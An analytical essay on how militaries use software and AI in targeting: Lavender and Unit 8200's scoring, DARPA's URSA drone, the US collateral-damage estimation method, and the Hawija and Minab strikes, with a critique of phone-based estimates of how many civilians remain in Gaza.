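In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April 2024 a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended the use of the software.

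The military's account is on the record, but it relies on the military's own assurances and on what its directives require. It published no test results, sample approvals or technical description with the statement. The officers said they had seen first-hand how colleagues used the system, including reviews that could take seconds. But they are anonymous, some were angry about the policy, and readers can't check what each of them could have seen.

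Other evidence supports part of the officers' account. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav, described how the unit found Hamas commanders in 2021. According to The Jerusalem Post, the unit started with known groups, worked out their close circles of contacts and relevant features, and ranked the results. Yoav credited new digital methods with helping to produce 200 new targets in a ten-day operation. Human Rights Watch, which analysed the lecture, believes the tool he described was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when or where the military used Lavender in the later war.

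Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts may be partly true, since the military describes what the tools were designed for and the officers describe what happened to them under pressure. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply published with the article that Elliott gave too much weight to unnamed sources. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, thinks nobody can settle the claims without full access to the systems. An investigation carried by the NZ Herald found that, starting years before the war, the military's top leaders fiercely debated the quality of intelligence gathered by AI.

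There is therefore good evidence that Israeli intelligence had software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and the flat denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture. The claims about the 90% figure and the changing cut-off still depend on the officers' testimony.

### Provoking a reaction from a drone

DARPA's page *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* (URSA) describes a programme that aimed to separate hostile from innocent people in cities before troops met them. Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) explains that, to get better evidence, a drone would approach an unknown person, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and record the response. It might repeat this several times, then send the results, with video and location, to a human who would decide what to do.

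The programme was modelled on a military checkpoint. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who ran the programme, gave the example of a van approaching at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it is carrying explosives or children. A stop sign, a flare and perhaps a warning shot each give the driver a chance to turn round, and soldiers learn something about the driver's intent from each response.

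Root acknowledged that people might ignore a drone because they were deaf, because the street was noisy or because they had a good reason to be outside, and that an innocent person might throw a rock at it out of anger. He also said that there was little data on how people react to drones, and that a badly designed test could terrorise the population. He said of the AI's judgement, "Is it going to be right? Absolutely not", though he expected it to be better than nothing.

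The software company Kitware reported that its team was the only one chosen for the second phase of DARPA's URSA program, with field tests planned from 2020 to spring 2022. Neither Kitware's page nor DARPA's gives accuracy results. One advantage of URSA over scoring people from stored data was that a civilian who received a warning could leave.

### Nobody knows the true labels

Training or testing a threat classifier requires examples of people whose true status is known. A person can usually label a truck correctly from a clear picture, but a picture of a man doesn't establish whether he belongs to an armed group. For most of the people a drone films, nobody ever finds out whether they belong to one.

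Developers fill the gap with assumptions. The NSA's analysts treated their random phones as innocent, although a few could have belonged to couriers. This probably had little effect on the false-alarm rate, because couriers were so rare. Having only seven known couriers was a bigger problem, because a miss rate calculated from seven people is a very unreliable estimate for couriers in general. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, warned in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that testing a model on its own training records would make the result worthless. He also complained that there were too few examples, which is the stronger criticism because the slides show that the analysts left each courier out of the training data when testing the model on that courier.

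Human Rights Watch says that the tool in the Israeli lecture used "positive unlabeled learning". Developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the software looks for unlabelled people who resemble the labelled ones. The results depend heavily on whom the developers label as militants. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A classifier trained on that data would treat a rescue worker's calls and movements as signs of a militant.

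More data of the same kind would not correct this, and the score would not reveal it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found the same problem in a harmless setting, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Where labels were consistently wrong, a model trained on them repeated the mistake with high confidence. Automatic searches for bad labels also failed, because they check each label against the predictions of a model trained on those same labels. People had to review the documents, but reviewers of suspected fighters often have no clear document to check.

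Records of the people killed in strikes can make training labels less accurate. Becker and Shane reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence after their deaths proved them innocent. The Director of National Intelligence denied in 2016 that the government automatically counted such men as combatants. Under such a rule, if strikes killed 100 unidentified men, of whom 50 were fighters, staff would record all 100 as fighters, and the method that selected them would appear to have been right every time instead of half the time. If developers then trained the next version on those records, it would learn to look for more men like the 50 civilians.

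### When a second source helps

The usual reply is that nobody should attack on a score alone. Sylvia, for instance, argues that analysts should confirm an identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. This can make identifications much more accurate. In the example with 10,000 fighters, 18,900 people were flagged. If a second source confirmed 90% of the real fighters among them and wrongly confirmed 10% of the civilians, 8,100 fighters and 990 civilians would remain flagged. The share of correct flags would rise from 48% to 89%.

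The calculation assumes that the two sources' errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the 9,900 wrongly flagged civilians have a feature that causes both sources to misidentify them as fighters. All 4,950 of them pass the second check, along with 495 of the other 4,950, so only 60% of the remaining flags are correct. If both sources misidentify all 9,900, the share falls to 45%, slightly lower than with no second check, because the check has removed some real fighters and no civilians.

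Several reports that identify the same person as a threat may all depend on one source. Suppose a man buys a second-hand phone that was previously used to call militants and was taken to their houses. A classifier could flag him because of the calls, a contact map could link him to the same militants, and a location tracker could show the visits. An analyst would see three reports that agree, but all of them would come from one phone. Reports from two agencies could also agree because both agencies received the same informant's story.

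Earlier suspicion can also be mistaken for new evidence. The NSA's analysts were encouraged when phones already marked for surveillance appeared near the top of their ranking. But if colleagues had marked those phones because of unusual travel, a classifier that looks for unusual travel would be likely to rank them highly whether or not their owners were couriers. An analyst who knows that software has flagged a man may also interpret ambiguous video of him as hostile, and the video is then not independent evidence.

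Wolf distinguishes between reviewers who judge whether the result seems right using the software's data and those who consider features the software did not use. New features help only if they separate fighters from civilians. The officers said that the only check required for suspected junior militants was whether the target was male. This check could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but it could not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter.

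Repeating a test can produce the same mistake each time. A deaf man will not respond to a drone's loudspeaker however many times the drone uses it, which is why Root suggested trying another signal, such as a laser on the ground. The best corroboration comes from a different source and shows the conduct that makes someone a target, such as video of a man loading rockets when the original suspicion came from his phone.

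Independent checks can also disappear during a mission. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) considers an armed drone that normally combines its own recognition software with a human operator and outside intelligence. If the drone loses communications, only the software is left. The paper argues that even if the drone still identifies the target correctly, this may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw.

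## How a collateral-damage estimate is calculated

A collateral-damage estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified. Analysts accept, for example, that a truck is a rocket launcher or a building is a bomb factory, and forecast the harm to civilians and civilian property around it. They do this mostly by drawing circles on a map and checking what lies inside them. They estimate the number of casualties only when they can't find a way to keep civilians out of the circles, or when the type of target is especially sensitive.

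The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all the American military services. Later versions aren't public. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites one dated 31 July 2024 that only users with military or government access can read. The school's lessons still follow the 2015 version's five levels under almost the same names, so the structure has probably survived, though the thresholds may have changed.

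### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs reduce the method to five questions that staff must answer before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as stored chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still achieve the aim?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
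5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The first question is whether the target has been identified. The analyst who prepares the estimate only confirms that someone else has done this, and stops if nobody has. The later steps will not reveal a mistaken identification, even though a footnote in the instruction attributes most collateral-damage incidents to misidentification.

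### The hazard radius and the hazard area

Analysts use the collateral effects radius, or hazard radius, to determine how far a weapon's danger extends. It is the distance from the point of impact beyond which the risk falls below a set threshold. Military engineers calculate these distances from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and publish them in restricted tables.

The analyst measures this radius outwards from the aim point or, for a larger target, from the edge of its outline. The ground within that distance is the collateral hazard area. If the radius were 100 metres, for example, the hazard area around a single truck would be a circle 200 metres across, and the area around a compound 50 metres wide would be 250 metres across.

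The radius combines the reach of the explosion with an allowance for missing. Delivery error describes how far weapons tend to land from the point at which they are aimed, and target-location error describes how far the target's true position may be from its recorded coordinates. For each, the tables use the distance that covers 90% of cases. The Joint Chiefs combine the two like this:

total error = √(delivery error² + target-location error²)

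If the delivery error were 6 metres and the location error 8 metres, the total would be √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. Adding the two errors would give 14 metres, which would be right only if they always pointed in the same direction. Because the figures cover 90% of cases, about one weapon in ten would land more than 10 metres from the true target even if everything worked normally.

The threshold that defines the radius depends on the level of analysis. At levels 1 to 3, a person outside the hazard area should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, meaning one that incapacitates them and needs treatment at a medical facility. The calculation assumes the person is standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform.

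This threshold still allows some harm. Suppose ten people are standing just outside the line and each has a 9% chance of a serious wound. The chance that at least one of them is seriously wounded is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%, if the injuries are independent. Most real cases would be less dangerous, because people are rarely all so close to the line and the tables use cautious assumptions. The engineers round distances up and, for guided weapons, assume the least accurate guidance system.

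At level 4, the threshold limits damage to buildings, because the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is that part of the building will fall on them. The instruction gives the limit in one place as less than 1% structural damage, and in others as less than a 1% probability of such damage. These are different standards, since the first limits the extent of the damage and the second limits its likelihood. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations have shown it to be a significant danger.

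### The five levels

At each level, the analyst draws a hazard area and checks whether it contains civilians or civilian objects such as buildings. If it contains none, the result is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If it contains any, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where stricter limits on the attack usually make the hazard area smaller.

| Level | Weapons considered | What makes the result "low" |
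|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Nothing civilian in the hazard area (10% wound threshold) |
| 2 | Guided weapons only | The same, with a smaller area |
| 3 | A particular warhead and means of delivery | The same, with an area for that warhead |
| 4 | A particular warhead, generally used so that the ground or the target building absorbs fragments | No civilian building in the hazard area (1% damage threshold) |
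| 5 | The option chosen at earlier levels | Estimated casualties no higher than a preset cut-off |

If the rocket truck in the invented strike stopped in an empty field, the result would probably be "low" at level 1, and the commander could use almost any weapon. If it stopped in the yard beside the house, the result would be "high" at level 1 and probably at the next two levels. Each further restriction protects civilians but leaves the commander fewer options, and may make the attack less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the attacking force.

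Analysts skip levels in some cases. If civilians are likely to be outdoors in the level 3 area, such as in a park, the final result must come from level 5, because level 4 protects only people indoors. Level 5 is also required for a target that serves both civilians and the enemy, such as a power station supplying homes and a barracks. Analysts then count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have better information. They also count people whom the enemy is using as human shields against their will or without their knowledge.

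### A worked casualty estimate

At level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet with a line for each civilian building or outdoor place that the attack would affect. The formula for each line is:

casualties = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

To find the affected area, the analyst multiplies a building's length, width and number of floors, then estimates, to the nearest 5%, what share of the building lies inside the hazard area. The analyst estimates the number of people from a table of typical daytime and nighttime densities for homes, shops, schools and other types of building. This table is blank in the released instruction because each regional command must supply its own figures.

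The casualty factor is the fraction of those people whom the analyst expects to become casualties. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. For people outdoors, it is always 1.0.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an armed group has a command post in a small house near a block of flats and a shop. The block has three floors of 50 by 40 feet, or 6,000 square feet in total. Half of that lies inside the hazard area, all in the outer half of the radius, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet and the factor is 0.25. The shop has one floor of 40 by 25 feet. All 1,000 square feet are inside the hazard area, and part of the shop is in the inner half of the radius, so its factor is 1.0.

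| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Factor | Casualties by day | Casualties by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 3,000 | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Shop | 1,000 | 8 / 0 | 1.0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Rounded up | | | | 10 | 5 |

If the cut-off were five, the analyst would record the result as "low" with the restriction "Night attack only". The analyst can therefore rate an attack "low" even when expecting five civilian casualties. The worksheet doesn't separate deaths from injuries.

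The worksheet also has a column for "episodic" events, such as a religious holiday, when a building may be much fuller than usual. If specialists have estimated how many casualties a chemical cloud or flood from the attack would cause, the analyst adds that number at the end.

Small changes in the inputs can greatly change the total. If a new measurement showed that one corner of the flats extended into the inner half of the radius, their factor would jump from 0.25 to 1.0 and the night estimate would rise from 5 to 18, even though the real danger changes gradually with distance. If the shopkeeper's family of four slept behind the shop, the correct night total would be 8.5, rounded up to 9, but a table that treats shops as empty at night would leave them out. If the analyst decided that a wall shielded the flats from the weapon's effects, the flats would not appear on the worksheet.

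Analysts can replace the table's densities with pattern-of-life information, such as a count of people seen entering the flats each evening. The Joint Chiefs allow this only while the identification and the observed pattern remain valid. They also require the analyst to warn the commander about the extra risk if no image from the past 90 days is available.

The Joint Chiefs say that staff must never present the result as a precise "casualty count". But the worksheet has no space for a range, so a commander sees "5" whether the analyst watched the building for a week or took every density from a table. Rounding up adds some caution for small numbers, as the 0.6 expected deaths from the small missile in the truck strike would become 1.

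### Field estimates

A certified analyst, usually in an operations centre, makes a formal estimate. When a target may disappear within minutes, the people directing or carrying out the attack can make a "field" estimate instead. They may be aircrew, artillery observers or the ground controllers who guide air strikes. They normally report the result by voice, and the Joint Chiefs want someone to record it for later review.

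The Joint Chiefs call estimating in the field a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They want field estimates to use the same concepts and tables as formal ones, and they require at least one certified analyst in the chain of approval. They don't normally allow a level 4 analysis in the field, which depends on working out how nearby buildings are constructed. That takes more time and intelligence data than a crew following a truck usually has.

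If the target is a moving truck, the hazard area depends on where the truck is when the weapon explodes. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 280 metres in 20 seconds. The tables assume a weapon's accuracy against a fixed target, so staff have to allow for the truck's speed and possible turns. One approach is to draw a circle with the hazard radius around each house along the road. If the truck will be inside any of these circles at impact, the result is "high".

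Some attacks need no estimate under this method. The Joint Chiefs exempt direct fire from tank guns and aircraft cannon, for example, because the risk comes mainly from where the rounds land rather than the explosions. They also say that the method does not limit self-defence, and that staff should not use it alone to justify delaying an attack on a lawful target. The law of war still applies in all these cases.

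### Software for the calculation

The method consists of measuring distances, looking up values and multiplying them, so a program can carry it out without machine learning. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners had software nicknamed "Bugsplat", which showed a bomb's predicted damage as an irregular blob, like an insect on a windscreen. The program named in the Joint Targeting School's current syllabus is the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation software, or DCIDE.

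Software can draw hazard areas and complete worksheets much faster than a person and with fewer arithmetic errors, but it can't correct bad inputs. The Joint Chiefs warn that automated tools give valid results only if places on the no-strike list are plotted accurately, and that coordinates from some coarser images are not good enough. If someone has plotted a clinic 40 metres from its true position, the program may show it outside the hazard area when it is actually inside.

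The course lasts five days and requires a security clearance. Students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam. The one-hour introduction to automation comes after the exams and is not tested, partly because not every school has the software. The lack of a test matters less because the 2015 instruction also requires analysts to show at their own workplace that they can use its tools before they produce estimates for real attacks.

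### French doctrine and the risk to friendly troops

Allied forces use much the same method. The Joint Targeting School lists schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands that teach its course. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine (CICDE), sets out the same five levels and is designed to be fully compatible with American and NATO practice.

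The American and French methods differ mainly in who sets the limits and who decides. The American instruction fixes the wound threshold at 10%, while in France the defence staff chooses the accepted risk to civilians and can change it between theatres of operations. CICDE gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. Two French strikes with the same "low" result could therefore expose civilians to very different risks in different campaigns.

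French doctrine also requires a more senior person to approve the attack at each higher level. The accepted risk stays the same from level 1 to level 4 because each level adds restrictions that offset civilians being closer. At level 5, restrictions can no longer do this, and CICDE says the decision-maker must understand that the attack will cause collateral damage.

CICDE treats the risk to friendly troops separately. When soldiers ask for a strike close to their position, planners use a "risk estimate distance", the distance from the target at which troops face a given probability of being incapacitated. The defence staff sets the acceptable probability and may accept more danger when necessary, for instance if the soldiers are about to be overrun.

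These distances do not correspond to the civilian thresholds, so a distance that is acceptable for troops cannot be used to judge whether a family in a nearby house is safe. The two also serve different purposes, since the law of war limits the harm an attacker may cause to civilians, while the risk to an army's own soldiers is a purely military matter.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several exclusions from their method, including unknown transient civilians such as the motorcyclist in the invented strike. Analysts do have to include crowds they can predict, for example at a football match or in rush-hour traffic. Leaving out passers-by is a large omission for drone strikes on vehicles, because other road users are often the people most at risk.

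The method also assumes that weapons and their guidance systems work as designed, and it ignores unknown delivery errors. The error formula covers the normal scatter of working weapons, but not a missile that lands in the next street because its guidance failed.

Engineers base most of the distances in the tables on rolling ground and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs warn that the hazard radius on flat, open ground can be significantly larger than the published one, and they leave it to commanders to allow for this. They also describe the method in the instruction as "conservative", which is fair for the rounding and the guidance assumptions but not for omissions like this one.

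The method also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when an attack sets off something at the target, such as stored ammunition or fuel. The Joint Chiefs say that nobody can measure or predict this damage consistently, and tell commanders to "remain cognizant" of the additional risk.

### Hawija

The clearest example of this omission's effect is a strike by crewed aircraft, for which planners used the same kind of estimate as for a drone strike. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. According to US military documents described by The Intercept (2022), American staff had predicted that the bombs would affect only one civilian structure, a shed.

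The bombs set off the explosives in the factory. A US military summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. According to a file held by USCENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, its air operations centre judged the reports of civilian casualties credible but could not confirm a number. The usual Dutch figure is at least 70 civilians killed. Researchers from the Iraqi group Al-Ghad, the Dutch organisation PAX and Utrecht University later estimated that at least 85 were killed, perhaps 500 were injured and about 6,000 homes were damaged.

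Afterwards, the American chief of targets wrote in an email that this had been "a perfectly accurate CDE [collateral-damage estimate] call", and pointed out that the method did not account for secondary explosions. By the method's rules he was right, since the forecast of damage to the shed covered only the effects of the bombs themselves. His staff had spent hours reworking the plan until the estimate allowed the strike to go ahead. The US summary also concluded that the attack had followed the law of war and the rules of engagement.

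Airwars found from a 2016 defence ministry investigation that a Dutch officer in Qatar, who could veto strikes by Dutch aircraft, knew the damage could exceed the estimate. DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020) reports that, according to other ministry papers, military chiefs were warned of the same risk and went ahead. They judged that the expected knock-on effect was not excessive given the military advantage.

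In January 2025, a Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, who had once been justice minister, concluded that the country had known the attack was risky, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths* adds that the decision relied heavily on limited American intelligence and that the Dutch did not know the size of the stockpile. The two accounts are compatible because planners can know that a bomb factory may explode without knowing how much explosive it holds.

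The Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament that the commission had reopened its inquiry in May 2025 and delivered an addendum in January 2026. A separate inquiry traced what had happened to video from a flight over the site, partly to establish what the Dutch detachment commander knew when he wrote his mission report.

Sources disagree about whether the planners could have calculated a better figure. The chief of targets wrote that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former Pentagon adviser then at Human Rights Watch, told The Intercept that planners can at least establish that explosives are present and estimate how big an explosion might be.

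Yager's argument is the stronger one. By a standard rule of blast engineering, the distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive. Eight times as much explosive only doubles the distance, so a poor guess at the amount can still give a useful distance. The Hawija stockpile was probably more than 18,000 kilograms, according to a Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015. A planner who assumed only a tenth of that would still have calculated nearly half the distance for the full amount. The calculation would have given the commander a worst case to consider alongside the shed, though it would not have shown whether everything would explode at once or how many people would die.

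The American method already accounts for comparable hazards. If an attack might release a chemical cloud or flood a valley, analysts must ask specialist agencies to estimate the casualties and add them to the total. The Joint Chiefs issued their revised instruction in December 2015, six months after the Hawija strike. They said it included lessons from the campaign against Islamic State, but it still excluded secondary explosions.

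## How software estimates how many civilians are present

Even if the planners had correctly forecast the explosion at Hawija, they would still have needed to know how many people were asleep nearby. If an analyst enters two people in the casualty worksheet for a house that holds ten, the estimate for that house is five times too low, however good the blast tables are.

Software can help estimate the number of civilians near a target by searching databases for nearby schools, clinics and homes, inferring from phone use how many residents remain in a district, or detecting people in live drone video. These methods measure different things. A database entry describes a building as of the entry's last update. Phone data show how much people in a neighbourhood are using the network, and a camera shows who is outdoors.

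### Searching databases around a target

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for places where civilians might gather, such as schools, hospitals and housing. Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the search always covers the global no-strike list. The user chooses the radius, which other data to search and how many times to run the check before a strike.

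Suppose a planner searches within 200 metres of the rocket truck and the software finds one clinic on record. The planner still has to use a density table or surveillance to find out how many people are in it. An empty result is harder to interpret, since a building may be in the wrong place in the data or missing from it.

The magazine notes that the no-strike list can be out of date. Palantir therefore wants to add fresher material, such as phone locations and recent photos or videos from social media and aid groups. Much of this is in a form that staff can't sort by hand fast enough for a targeting cycle. Target Workbench, a Palantir application that the US Air Force uses, has optional AI tools that scan such material for signs of civilians, including transient ones. A user confirms each detection or rejects it as false, and later collateral concern checks can include the confirmed ones.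 This review doesn't catch signs of civilians that the tools missed.

David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, welcomes these tools but told the magazine he would not use them against an invasion of Taiwan. He suggested that a war with China could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and that the most important would be in bunkers far from civilians. A Defense Department official told the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk. The war with Iran was closer to the war Deptula described than to the one in Afghanistan, with 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

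### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Although this was not a drone strike, it shows what can happen when planners rely on an outdated record. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

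The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. According to another Bloomberg story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), that tool was not connected to MIDB, the military's official database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected its entry in MIDB.

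MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists. An analyst who wrongly classifies a school as a naval facility can therefore make it a possible target and keep it off the no-strike list. Searching the no-strike list would not reveal the error, because both lists depend on the same classification.

The military has known about such problems for years. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update critical information on targets there.

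The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images of Minab. Those images would date from about 2019, after the wall was built and the pitch marked out. If so, newer images might have looked much the same, and software comparing the two sets might have found no important change. To reveal the mistake, the software would have had to compare either set with images from before the wall was built, when the military label was still correct.

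### The dispute over AI's role

In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials blamed the people who build and maintain target lists. Computer vision could have compared old and new images, and even an internet search would have found the school. But staff normally request such a comparison only after a human reviewer notices something odd, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one.

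In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Using Maven, staff did much of the work of preparing target lists in minutes rather than the hours it had taken in past conflicts. The officials said some staff at USCENTCOM, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

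It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either, partly because of staff cuts.

These accounts are compatible because software can contribute to a mistake without producing false output. The public evidence suggests that people, not AI, misclassified the school, years before the war. But if staff thought Maven was checking the records, they had less reason to check them themselves and could take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

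Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in late June. Such a check might well have caught the error in Minab, because the school was easy to find online. It would be less useful for detecting families sheltering in a warehouse, because no map would show the building as a home.

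On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had failed to update its intelligence or verify that the building was a military objective. It also said the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there. This detail is not in the Pentagon officials' account, and it would mean that the old classification was not the only faulty information.

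Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission believed the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them.

The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October. Officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained language to force the report's release.

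### Estimating residents from phone use

In Gaza, the Israeli military has estimated how many people are in a building from the amount of phone activity in the surrounding area. It has used these estimates for air strikes in general, including bombing by crewed aircraft. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains the method. The military divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. An automatic system estimates how many phones are active in each sector from the signals that reach cellphone towers. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, the military estimates what share of the residents remain. Intelligence officers then apply that share to the building they plan to attack:

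estimated people in the building = prewar residents × estimated share of the sector's residents who remain

If phone use in a sector is at 20% of its prewar level, the system treats the sector as 80% evacuated. It then records two people in a house where ten lived before the war.

The military first used the system to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. In October 2023, the military showed journalists a large map at its southern headquarters, with each sector coloured according to how many people had left. Officers said this information helped determine what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use. According to reports collected by Human Rights Watch, the system tracked more than a million phones. That was close to the number of mobile subscriptions in Gaza, but less than one phone for every two residents.

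*Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (+972 Magazine, 2025) cites two intelligence sources who described the system in use in May 2025. Areas marked green were supposed to have 0% to 20% of their population left. One source said an area of Khan Younis was marked green although it clearly had not emptied, and blamed "a bunch of incredibly crappy algorithms". The sources said the army often lowered its estimate of casualties for each house by the evacuation rate without examining the house in detail.

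### Why the phone count can be wrong

A phone with a dead battery lowers the count as much as a phone whose owner has left. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, the fuel blockade shut down Gaza's only power station, and the war heavily damaged the phone network.

Suppose a sector had 1,000 residents and 400 active phones before the war, and half the residents have since left with half the phones. That leaves 500 people and 200 phones. If half of those phones then run out of power, the system detects 100 of the original 400 and estimates that 25% of the residents remain. For a house that held ten people, it estimates an average of 2.5 instead of the correct average of five.

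Each phone's location is also approximate. Triangulation from cellphone towers can place a phone in the wrong sector. This error matters most near a boundary between an emptied area and one full of displaced people.

If people who don't carry phones, such as young children and some elderly or disabled people, are more likely to stay than everyone else, phone use drops faster than the population does, and estimates based on it are too low. Muhammad Shehada, a political analyst from Gaza, told +972 Magazine that those who stay behind include elderly and disabled people, children and orphans with no one to help them leave. The share of phones still active would be a fair guide to the share of people still present only if people with and without phones left at the same rate.

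The number of prewar residents may also be wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data, apparently posted by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The data included population figures for each of the 620 sectors, and these were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's population had not been born a decade earlier. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the figures, though they resembled press descriptions of the monitoring system.

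### The clustering problem

Even if the phone count and the census were perfect, the estimate for a particular house could be badly wrong. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with ten people in each, and 800 of the 1,000 residents leave. The model correctly estimates that 20% remain and assigns two people to every house. That is correct for every house only if exactly two people stayed in each one.

A family may stay or leave together, and families that stay may move in with relatives, but the model produces the same figure in every case.

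| How the 200 remaining people live | Occupied houses | People in each occupied house | Model's figure per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole families stay | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Two families share each house | 10 | 20 | 2 |

If whole families stay, the model still gives the correct total of 200. It counts two people too many in each of the 80 empty houses and eight too few in each of the 20 occupied ones, so the errors cancel out. If an army bombed houses at random, the estimates would also be correct on average.

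An army hunting a particular person does not choose houses at random. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that tracks phones and notifies operators when a person marked as a target enters a specific location. According to press reports, that location is often a family home. If operators followed 20 targets to the 20 occupied houses, the model would predict 40 people, but the houses would hold 200, including the targets.

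Two is a reasonable average before anyone knows whether a particular house is occupied, because there is a 20% chance that ten people are inside. Once operators know that the target is at home, the house is occupied and the expected number is ten. The 80% reduction for evacuation no longer applies, because the residents evidently stayed. Applying it anyway is the most serious flaw in the method, and more accurate phone data would not correct it.

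There is some evidence of errors on this scale. +972 Magazine reported that the bombing of one school in spring 2025 killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. Schools sheltering displaced people are an extreme form of clustering, and the number of prewar residents doesn't indicate how many people are inside. But one unnamed school can't show how large the error usually was.

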